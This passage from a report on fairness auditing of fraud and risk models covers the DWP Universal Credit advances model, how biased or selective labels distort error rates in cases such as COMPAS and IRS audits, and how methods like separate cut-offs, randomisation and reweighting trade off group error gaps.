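| Ages 16–24 and 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Ages 25–34 and 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Ages 45–54 and 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Ages 55–65 and 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.98 |
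| Couples and single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| Reported illness and none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The age comparison differs from the nationality comparison because precision was also unequal. The model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were little more than half as likely to be correct. Honest people in the older group were therefore three or four times as likely to be referred as those in the younger group. Higher prevalence alone doesn't produce this combination, because under Camp's conditions the group flagged more often should have precision at least as high as the other group's. Either the score was not calibrated by age or the two age groups' scores had differently shaped distributions. A score that overstates older applicants' risk would fit the figures.

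The department calls an outcome "good" when the two ratios move in the same direction, even if referral rates and precision differ between groups. It takes the shared direction as a sign that the model refers a group's requests at a rate consistent with the prevalence of fraud among them. By this test, the model did well for couples, people who reported an illness and applicants under 35, but poorly for non-UK nationals and people over 44.

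The test can't show what the department wants it to show, because precision doesn't measure prevalence. Suppose 2% of requests in one group and 1% in another are fraudulent, and the model catches half of the frauds in each group with a precision of 50%. It then refers 2% of the first group's requests and 1% of the second's, in proportion to fraud. The department's test would still find an inconsistency, because the first group has twice the referral rate but the same precision.

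An outcome can also pass the test and still be bad for honest people. Couples passed because their referral rate and precision were both lower than those of single claimants. But precision for couples was only about a quarter of that for single claimants, so most referrals of couples must have been mistaken. If more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct, honest couples were referred at a higher rate than honest single people, even though couples were referred less often overall.

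The department warns against treating any of these ratios as evidence of which groups commit more fraud. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a request counted under one nationality or age band may come from someone outside it. Jesus and colleagues suggested the same about older bank customers.

### How many people did the model refer?

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025 under the same title as the assessment, omits the scale of the model's use on the ground that disclosing it could hinder crime prevention. The age figures still put an upper limit on some referral rates. The model referred applicants aged 66 or older 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. It can't have referred more than 100% of the older group, so it referred at most 2.0% of the younger one. By the same reasoning, it referred at most 5.7% of people aged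 55 to 65. People over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data, so the ratio is a poor guide to how the model treats that age group in general, but the limits still hold for the requests in the assessment.

The false positive rates were therefore lower than those in the Amsterdam data, even where the ratio between groups was high. The consequences of a mistaken referral were also milder. Advances that staff approved after a referral had a median delay of one day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged were usually paid the same day. These figures leave out honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused.

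In a letter that month, Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had refused about 7,000 requests over three years because of the model, and that it had directly saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year. If the model referred 2% of some 1.4 million requests a year, its precision was about 8%, and if it referred 0.5%, its precision was about 33%.

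The department can't state the true prevalence of fraud. Schofield wrote that it has no formal programme of random checks on advances and infers the level of fraud from wider statistics. But it does send a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, partly to monitor false negatives. The department could use the outcomes of that sample and the number of requests it represents to estimate separate false negative rates for UK and non-UK nationals, though the estimates might be imprecise if the sample contained few frauds.

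The department also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which it describes as a combination, "in equal proportions", of low-risk and high-risk requests. If half of the sample is high-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate must be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the ratio can't exceed 2. The description must therefore be incomplete or mean something else, and the 2.9 figure can't be used to estimate prevalence or the false negative rate.

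### Later reviews of the British model

Before the 2025 assessment found differences between groups, an equality analysis of the advances model had found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That analysis was among the documents released in response to 51 freedom of information requests about the department's fraud detection, which Currie and Spring (2025) examined in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*. Age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the 2025 assessment covered, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's optional equality questions.

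DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model in use, but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes this criticism and reports that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" during 2026. On 3 September, the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about that assessment.

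In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that IMA staff visited the department, saw classified information and were assured that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage from the model.

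Leaving nationality out of a model's inputs doesn't ensure that it flags nationalities at equal rates. Smart Check didn't use nationality, yet it flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.5 times as often as Dutch ones. The department's own ratio of 2.27 shows that referral rates also differed in its system without nationality as an input. The 2025 assessment counts EU citizens together with all other non-UK nationals. The classified information may have included separate results for EU citizens, but the IMA's public summary gives no error rates.

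In October an opposition MP asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the rates. The answer is compatible with the use of the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a decision on payment, but it does not show how the model's referrals and their outcomes differed between groups.

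The department is extending the approach to people who already receive Universal Credit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing a model in November to choose claims for review, with staff making all decisions. These reviews cover claims that may be incorrect through fraud or honest error, so an auditor would need to know the prevalence of incorrect claims in each group, not just the share of fraudsters.

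## When the recorded fraud rates are wrong

An auditor calculates error rates by comparing a model's flags with records of who committed fraud. If those records are less accurate for one group than for another, two groups that commit fraud at the same rate can have different recorded rates. A model trained on the records will learn the false difference, and an auditor who relies on the same records may miss the resulting harm.

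### How recorded prevalence can differ when conduct doesn't

A benefits office learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 applicants, and 2% of each group commit fraud. The office investigates a random 10% of group A and a random 5% of group B, so it finds about 20 frauds in A and 10 in B. If it counts everyone else as honest, group A appears to have twice as much fraud as group B.

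The office could instead leave out everyone it didn't investigate, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls the "known good-bad" approach. Lenders often use "reject inference" instead, which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. The paper notes that most methods for making classifiers fair don't account for missing outcomes. Leaving out the uninvestigated works if the office chose its cases at random. But investigators usually choose suspicious cases, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did for the data used to train Smart Check, so fraud is more common in their files than among applicants in general.

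Banks that screen new accounts eventually discover the frauds they let through, but they never find out whether a blocked applicant was honest. If a bank records all blocked applicants as fraudsters, the honest ones are mislabeled in the next model's training data. In an experiment that simulated this cycle, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) found that the groups' false positive rates were similar at first but tended to move apart as wrong labels accumulated, even after a fairness correction.

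Investigators can also reach the wrong conclusion. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used risk profiles to choose which students' grants to check. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background, and students won one case in four. Students who go to court aren't a random sample, so the share of cases they won isn't the error rate for all of DUO's decisions, and judges couldn't correct mistakes in cases that never reached court.

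Sometimes the fraud label is right but the recorded group is wrong, because fraudsters lie about their age or nationality, as DWP warns. Suppose each group has 10,000 applicants who really belong to it, 100 of whom commit fraud, and 300 outsiders apply under false identities as members of group A. Prevalence is then 400 / 10,300 = 3.9% in group A and 1% in group B. A score can be calibrated for everyone who claims to belong to group A and still put its honest members under extra suspicion because of what outsiders did. Better identity checks might help those members, but correcting fraud labels wouldn't.

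### What false labels do to an audit

Suppose group A has 10,000 people, of whom 200 commit fraud, and investigators have wrongly recorded another 200 as fraudsters. The model flags 150 of the real fraudsters, 150 of the mislabelled people and 200 of the other 9,600.

| Group A | According to the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 400 / 10,000 = 4% | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 9,600 = 2.1% | 350 / 9,800 = 3.6% |
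| False negative rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| Precision | 300 / 500 = 60% | 150 / 500 = 30% |

An auditor who trusts the records counts the 150 flagged mislabelled people as successes, and so understates the harm to honest people.

Now suppose group B also has 200 frauds among 10,000 people, but its records are correct. The model flags 150 of the frauds and 200 honest people, so the false positive rate is 2.0%, the false negative rate is 25% and precision is 43%. Calculated from the records, error rates are almost the same in the two groups, and precision is higher in group A. In fact, honest people in group A are 1.75 times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and precision is lower in group A.

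The records understate group A's false positive rate because the model flags three quarters of the mislabelled people. It may have learned which facts make investigators suspicious. If the investigators' mistakes were random, the model would flag mislabelled people about as often as other honest people, or about 4 of the 200. The recorded false positive rate would then be correct, but the recorded false negative rate would be 246 / 400 = 62%, even though the model misses only 25% of actual frauds.

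Bad labels can also create a gap where none exists. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, audited speech recognition systems in India and found that they performed differently for urban and rural populations. The differences disappeared after a careful and expensive correction of the labels.

Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of false labels by adding invented groups to their bank data. In one experiment, groups A and B had the same size and real fraud rate. The researchers then relabelled random honest applications in group A as fraudulent until its recorded fraud rate was twice group B's. They changed only the training data, so they could still measure errors against the original test labels. Group A had the higher false positive rate, and the gap was larger than when group A really had twice as much fraud. Precision was also lower in group A. The researchers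 attribute this to group A's inflated fraud rate combined with the models' less accurate information about it.

Their other experiment started with twice as much real fraud in group A. This time they relabelled random frauds in group A as honest until the recorded rates were equal. The models then tended to have similar false positive rates and similar false negative rates in both groups.

So wrong labels can widen or narrow the error gaps, depending on which labels are wrong. But these experiments used random mistakes and left the test set untouched. A real office usually has to audit its model with records from the same investigators who produced the training data, and their mistakes may follow a pattern that the model can learn.

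Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether recorded labels are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in several datasets. On the COMPAS data, one model's balanced accuracy (the average of its true positive and true negative rates) was 0.67 with the original labels, 0.68 with a fifth of that group's positive labels changed, and 0.58 with four fifths changed.

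### How much error would change the COMPAS findings?

An auditor who doesn't know how many labels are wrong can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how many would have to be wrong to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, because COMPAS audits use arrests to measure reoffending and so miss people who reoffend without being caught.

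They made two simplifying assumptions. Everyone recorded as reoffending really did so, and the records for Black defendants are correct. The only errors are then white defendants who reoffended but weren't caught. These hidden reoffenders are a share α of all white defendants, and α₁ is the share who were both hidden and flagged. Moving them to the correct row of the confusion table gives

true FPR = (wrongly flagged in the records − α₁) / (recorded non-reoffenders − α)

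true FNR = (missed in the records + α − α₁) / (recorded reoffenders + α)

with every quantity a share of all white defendants. Recorded reoffending was 12 percentage points lower among white defendants, so α = 0.12 would make the true rates equal. The table applies the formulas to the published error rates.

| | FPR | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
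| If COMPAS flagged none of the hidden reoffenders | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| If it flagged 52% of them | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| If it flagged all of them | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

Even if both groups reoffended equally often, Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate, no matter which white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded. Under these assumptions, the difference in recorded prevalence can't fully explain the error gaps.

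The gaps could be larger than they appear. The false positive gap shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the false negative gap shrinks only if it flagged more than 52%, so the two gaps can't both shrink. Between those values, both grow. The 52% row is a natural middle case because COMPAS flagged 52% of the white defendants known to have reoffended.

The finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race is more fragile. COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores, and at about 7% it could fail whatever their scores. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if all had a risk grade of 8, or 30 if they were spread over grades 6 to 8. These limits are worst cases, and they are too pessimistic if hidden reoffenders are in fact scattered across the grades, as Fogliato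 and colleagues expect.

Label error can also make a calibrated score look biased. A score that the same researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overstate white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to other kinds of error. It reproduced the COMPAS limits with a general program, then reversed the first assumption so that all the errors were false records of reoffending, which changed the limits considerably. It also examined 14 standard datasets and found at least one serious measurement problem in each, such as doubtful labels or missing people. In an income dataset, wrong labels for 5% of people and missing data on another 5% were enough to allow the largest possible error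 gap in a model designed to have none. Across the datasets, precision parity was the most sensitive to wrong labels, and equal flag rates, which don't depend on outcomes, were the least sensitive.

A sensitivity analysis doesn't show which group has more hidden offenders. For drug offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested. But for violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used police records from 16 US states and found that arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, largely because arrests were less common in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. An auditor who assumes that police records always overstate offending by Black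 people could therefore correct the figures in the wrong direction.

### What random checks can reveal

Without new information, an auditor can only narrow down the possibilities. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates the range of accuracy and fairness that is compatible with the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. This works only as well as that model predicts for people whose outcomes nobody has seen. Random checks reveal some of the missing outcomes.

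The US tax authority, the IRS, audits some taxpayers at random. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 of these audits to investigate why the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. For each group, Bayes' rule gives

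share of honest people audited = audit rate × share of audited people who are honest / share of all people who are honest

If the IRS audits 3% of a group, 10% of those it audits are honest, and 60% of the whole group is honest, then it audits 0.5% of the group's honest members (3% × 10% ÷ 60%). The first two figures come from ordinary audits, and the third comes from random audits.

Among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreported tax, including zero, so a difference in underreporting could not fully explain the gap. The random audits also showed that which group would be audited more depends on what the IRS looks for. If it had chosen the claimants who underreported the most total tax, it would have audited 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others. If it had chosen those who overclaimed the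 most in credits, the figures would have been 2.31% and 1.23%.

When fraud is rare, an office has to check many unflagged people at random to estimate how much fraud it misses. If it checks 300 unflagged cases and finds no fraud, the true fraud rate among unflagged cases could still be about 1%. At the benefits office described at the start, the model misses 100 frauds among 8,500 unflagged people in group A and 50 among 9,750 in group B. Checking 1,000 unflagged people in each group would uncover about 12 frauds in A and 5 in B. The 95% confidence intervals for the false negative rate would then be roughly 15% to 37% in group A and 25% to 70% in group B, which overlap even though the true rates are 25% and 50%. To estimate group B's rate to within 10 percentage points, the office would have to check about 3,200 people, a third of the group's unflagged members.

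Such checks are expensive because most of them find nothing. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) treats the choice of tax audits as a compromise between catching underreported tax and reliably estimating it across the whole population. An office can reduce the cost by checking more of the people who score just below the cut-off, if it weights each result correctly.

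False fraud labels are easier to find, but the office has to look for them mainly among the people the model flagged. In the example with 200 mislabelled people, the model flagged 150, so checks of unflagged cases could find only the other 50. If independent investigators re-examined 100 of the 300 flagged people whom the office had recorded as fraudsters, they would find that about half were honest.

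More checks don't help if the checkers are biased. Suppose the benefits office checks every unflagged person, and its checkers wrongly label 2% of the honest people in group A as frauds but make no mistakes in group B. They would report 268 missed frauds in group A instead of 100, which raises its apparent false negative rate from 25% to 47%. The rate in group B is 50%, so this small bias would hide almost all of the gap between the groups.

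DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with high-risk ones and doesn't tell staff which are which. This can prevent staff from refusing a request just because the model flagged it, but it doesn't remove prejudice about an applicant's age or nationality. Hiding those details where possible could help. Having a second person judge the same file independently could also help, though both people may share the same prejudice.

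Statistical tests for biased labels have a similar weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looked for mistakes in human-drawn outlines on medical and other images by comparing them with a model's predictions. When the researchers shrank half of one group's outlines, their measure of the error's direction reached −6.1%. When they shrank all of that group's outlines, it weakened to −2.9%, because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were correct.

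Researchers can avoid relying on the same officials by using an outside source. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) combined police records with a survey that asks people about crimes against them and found that offenders were much less likely to be arrested than police records alone suggested. Benefit fraud has no individual victims to survey, so an office would need other evidence, such as employers' pay records or appeal results.

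## What happens when one gap is corrected

If the evidence is equally good in two groups, an office can close the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates with one change of cut-offs. If the evidence is weaker for one group, the office has to choose which gap to close or make some decisions at random.

### When both groups share a ROC curve

In the normal model, if the office flags everyone with a fraud probability of at least 20%, it requires evidence of 1.90 in group A, where 4% of applicants commit fraud, and 2.60 in group B, where 1% do. If it instead requires the same evidence from everyone, the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, because they share a ROC curve. The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants in each group when the office requires evidence of 2.

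| | Fraud probability of at least 20% | Evidence of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged, A and B | 278 and 46 | 218 and 225 |
| Frauds found, A and B | 217 and 27 | 200 and 50 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 2.9% and 0.5% | 2.3% and 2.3% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 46% and 73% | 50% and 50% |
| Precision, A and B | 44% and 37% | 48% and 18% |

The new cut-offs correspond to fraud probabilities of about 24% in group A and 7% in group B. Both gaps close in this model only if the odds at the two cut-offs have the same ratio as the groups' odds of fraud, about four to one. The same rule holds in the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, where lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 in the group with 30% prevalence closed both gaps.

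The correction moves mistakes from group A to group B. Group A's share of the wrongly flagged people falls from 86% to 49%. In total, the office flags about 120 more honest people and finds 6 more frauds (250 instead of 244). That is 20 extra false alarms for each extra fraud, although the office had been willing to accept only four. If it instead keeps false alarms at their old total of 324 by requiring evidence of 2.13 from everyone, it finds 224 frauds, 20 fewer than before the correction.

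With equal error rates, the office still flags 4.2% of group A and 2.8% of group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when both error rates are equal, the difference in flag rates is the difference in prevalence multiplied by the true positive rate minus the FPR. Here that is 3 percentage points × (0.50 − 0.023) = 1.4 points. To close this gap while keeping the error rates equal, the office would have to flag frauds and honest people at the same rate. The paper proves that if the groups are equally large, at least 2.5% of the office's decisions would then be wrong, an error rate it could match by flagging nobody.

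Real groups rarely have exactly the same ROC curve, but results from medical imaging suggest that they often sit at different points on similar curves. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models, each with one cut-off for all patients. In 86 of them, the racial group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest true positive rate, and in 113 the two rates tended to rise together across racial groups. In such cases, separate cut-offs could narrow the gaps in both rates, although the groups' curves may still differ.

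### When the evidence about one group is weaker

If the frauds' mean evidence is 1.5 in group B and still 2 in group A, group B's ROC curve lies below group A's everywhere except at its ends. The office then cannot equalise both error rates with any pair of fixed cut-offs unless it flags everybody or nobody.

| Rule | Evidence needed, A and B | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud probability of at least 20% | 1.90 and 2.89 | 2.9% and 0.2% | 46% and 92% |
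| Equal FPR | 2 and 2 | 2.3% and 2.3% | 50% and 69% |
| Equal FNR | 2 and 1.5 | 2.3% and 6.7% | 50% and 50% |
| Both equal, with a lottery in A | 1.69 and 2 | 2.3% and 2.3% | 69% and 69% |

Compared with the equal-FPR rule, the equal-FNR rule finds 19 more frauds in group B and flags 436 more honest people there. It also reverses the original FPR gap, making honest people in group B almost three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

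The lottery in the last row comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The office lowers group A's cut-off to 1.69 and then ignores a random 51% of the people who reach it. This gives group A the same error rates as group B, at a point below group A's own ROC curve. The office finds 123 of group A's frauds instead of 200, and nothing changes for group B. Hardt and colleagues write that a classifier with equal error rates must treat everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

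*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the best rule for each goal. To equalise only the FPR or only the FNR, an office needs one fixed cut-off per group. Equalising both generally requires deciding some cases by lottery. To equalise precision, the best rule in one group may be to flag people *below* some score and spare those above it, because leaving out the people most likely to have committed fraud lowers precision.

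An office can sometimes avoid the lottery by allowing a small gap in error rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023) give an example in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* where allowing a gap of 5 percentage points was enough.

### Separate cut-offs for borrowers

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with data on who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They imagined a lender that profits from any set of borrowers in which at least 82% don't default, and calculated its profit under several rules. The most profitable rule sets a separate cut-off for each racial group, at the score where 82% of that group's members don't default.

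| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score cut-off for every racial group | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would not default, and among people who would | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

If default is the property sought and a refusal is a flag, the second rule closes the FPR gap and the third closes both the FPR and FNR gaps. Closing the FNR gap costs the lender more than closing the FPR gap because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. The third rule also makes loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race.

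Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the lender bears this cost. Under the most profitable rule, a lender has little reason to learn more about a small group for which its scores are poor predictors. But if it must equalise error rates, it can raise its profit by improving its predictions for that group.

They also show that an auditor can't tell from error rates what a correction does to individuals. In one scenario, a score combines evidence about a person's conduct, such as a driving record, with a fact that only indicates their group, such as the language they speak at home. Equalising the error rates means ignoring the language. In the other scenario, the score is based only on wealth, which fully explains the risk of default but differs between groups. Equalising the error rates means judging equally wealthy people differently by group. The two scenarios can have the same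 scores, outcomes and error rates in every group, so an auditor has to know what the inputs mean to tell them apart.

Many researchers have tried to improve on separate cut-offs by changing the training data or the training process. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on US census and medical survey data to compare 20 combinations of models and fairness methods. They took the most accurate model for each task and varied its cut-offs by group. For every size of error gap, the adjusted models did at least as well as the others, within the margin of error. Some of the fairness methods also took about ten times as long to train.

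This fits a theorem by Hardt and colleagues that adjusting the cut-offs of a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal classifier among those with equal error rates. But Cruz and Hardt measured success by overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of a fraud model when fraud is rare. They also tested only tabular data, not images or text.

### What separate cut-offs would cost in bail decisions

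In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated how much equalizing false positive rates would reduce public safety. They used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS figures. Their own risk model, which did not use race, predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They assumed judges would detain the riskiest 30% of defendants before trial.

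With a single cut-off, judges would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, they would detain 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues then found the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime under each of three fairness requirements, while still detaining 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
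|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

With equal false positive rates, about 4 in every 100 defendants are detained instead of released, and the same number of higher-risk defendants are released in their place. The people released are expected to commit 7% more violent crime than those released under a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't report how the correction would change the false negative rates.

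If the number of detainees stays fixed, correcting the gap means detaining fewer people from one group and more from another. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) similarly interprets separate cut-offs as redistributing a limited amount of help in systems that identify students at risk of failing. Being flagged benefits these students, so the ones who lose out are those the system no longer flags.

The cost estimate depends on arrest records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that such estimates confuse predicting arrests with predicting crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a rule that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime just as well or better.

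This is a sound reason to doubt the precise figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent crime, and Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that white offenders were generally *more* likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery. If that were also true in Broward County, the records would understate the risk posed by white defendants, and the single cut-off might not be the safest rule either. Equalizing false positive rates could then increase violent crime by less than 7%, though not for the reason Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give. The increase could also be larger than 7% if the defendants whom the correction would release committed most of the unrecorded crimes.

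### Where the law limits separate cut-offs

Under American law, a decision-maker commits *disparate treatment* by discriminating intentionally or by explicitly taking a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, into account, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule has an unjustified or avoidable effect on a protected group. Using a separate cut-off for each race explicitly takes race into account, so it risks being disparate treatment even if it is meant to reduce a disparity. A single cut-off avoids that risk but can still lead to a disparate impact claim.

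The rule is especially clear in hiring, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

In European Union law, the closest equivalent of disparate treatment is *direct discrimination*. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a study of algorithms that favour one group, includes a bail scenario inspired partly by proposals for race-specific cut-offs. It notes that the European test depends on the grounds for a decision, whereas the American test requires intent to discriminate. An office that deliberately sets cut-offs by race could fail either test.

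Lawyers also disagree about what anti-discrimination law is for. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes an *anti-classification* view, which considers any difference in treatment based on a protected characteristic discriminatory. On the opposing *anti-subordination* view, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means considering who belongs to which group. Using separate cut-offs for different groups conflicts with the anti-classification view but can serve the aims of anti-subordination.

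A ban on using group membership doesn't always prevent equal error rates. In the normal model, as in the experiments of Pombal and colleagues, hiding the group label is enough to equalize them, and the uncorrected rule treats people with the same evidence differently. But when other inputs act as proxies for group, the office usually needs the group label to make the correction.

### Withholding scores at random

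Separate cut-offs leave the scores unchanged. If judges or caseworkers see the scores and make their own decisions, an office may want to equalise an error rate in the scores while keeping them calibrated by group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen people with their group's average. The scores stay calibrated because 4% of a random selection of group A's members are frauds, which matches the 4% score they receive.

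In the earlier example of a calibrated score, the average-score FNR was 15% in group A and 60% in group B, while the average-score FPR was about 0.6% in both. To equalise the FNR, the office would have to withhold the scores of 56% of group A's members. This would raise group A's FNR to 60% and its FPR from 0.6% to 2.5%, creating a gap in FPR without improving the predictions for anyone in group B.

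Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated score can do better unless the office improves its predictions for the group with the higher error rate. They tested the method on three datasets:

- In income data, it equalised the average-score FNR for men and women but widened the FPR gap.
- In data on heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older patients, counting a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. The combined cost was already nearly equal, so the method changed little.
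- In COMPAS data, it could not equalise the average-score FPR for Black and white defendants. The score for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving all of them the same average score.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a compromise. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) later compared fairness methods on synthetic data, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Adjusting a finished model's decisions reduced group gaps more reliably than changing the data or the training. However, the method from Pleiss and colleagues gave the most variable results of those that adjust decisions, which also suggests caution.

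### Reweighting and resampling

An office can also reweight its training data, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, to remove the link between group and outcome. Resampling has a similar effect but repeats or drops cases instead of weighting them. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) showed on three datasets that reweighting works as intended, but that another method, which rewrites the data, often left no positive cases.

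Ionescu and colleagues explain that if a model has each person's group as an input, reweighting makes it use the overall prevalence instead of the group's own. In the normal model, the office then requires the same evidence from everyone, which closes both error gaps. But the amount of evidence required depends on the relative size of the groups, because the larger group has more influence on the overall prevalence.

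| Group A's share of applicants | Overall prevalence | Evidence needed | FPR in both groups | FNR in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 2.37 | 0.9% | 64% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.14 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 1.98 | 2.4% | 49% |

Before reweighting, the false negative rate was 46% in group A and 73% in group B. If group A is a small minority, the gap closes mostly because the office misses more of group A's frauds. If group A is a large majority, the gap closes mostly because the office finds more of group B's.

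The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues had the same result. When the group with higher prevalence made up a fifth of the population, reweighting raised its FNR from 31% to 37%, which added 82 missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for 74% of the reduction in the FNR gap, compared with 15% when the group with higher prevalence was the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the change.

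Whether those missed cases are harmful depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Ionescu and colleagues have medical screening in mind, where a missed patient goes without care. In fraud detection, honest members of the same group would benefit, because the published figures imply that the group's FPR fell from about 3.8% to 3.0%.

Reweighting can also overcorrect. The decision tree in these simulations started with almost no FNR gap, and reweighting created one of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. An office should therefore measure both error rates in each group before and after reweighting.

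### Better evidence about one group

All of these methods redistribute mistakes without adding information about individuals. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, which she calls "affirmative information". She compares this with lowering the group's cut-off, using the loan model described earlier. That model approved a smaller share of reliable payers in the less educated group. In her data, 93% of the more educated group and 89% of the less educated group paid their bills.

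To simulate better data, Reich gave the model many more facts about less educated applicants, including their household finances, family structure, food security and use of social programmes. The model's average squared error for that group fell from 0.098 to 0.092. She kept the same cut-off for both groups and left the predictions for more educated applicants unchanged.

At every cut-off, using the additional data led to a higher repayment rate than lowering the cut-off for the less educated group. The additional data also raised approvals among reliable payers in that group at many cut-offs, but by less than lowering the cut-off did.

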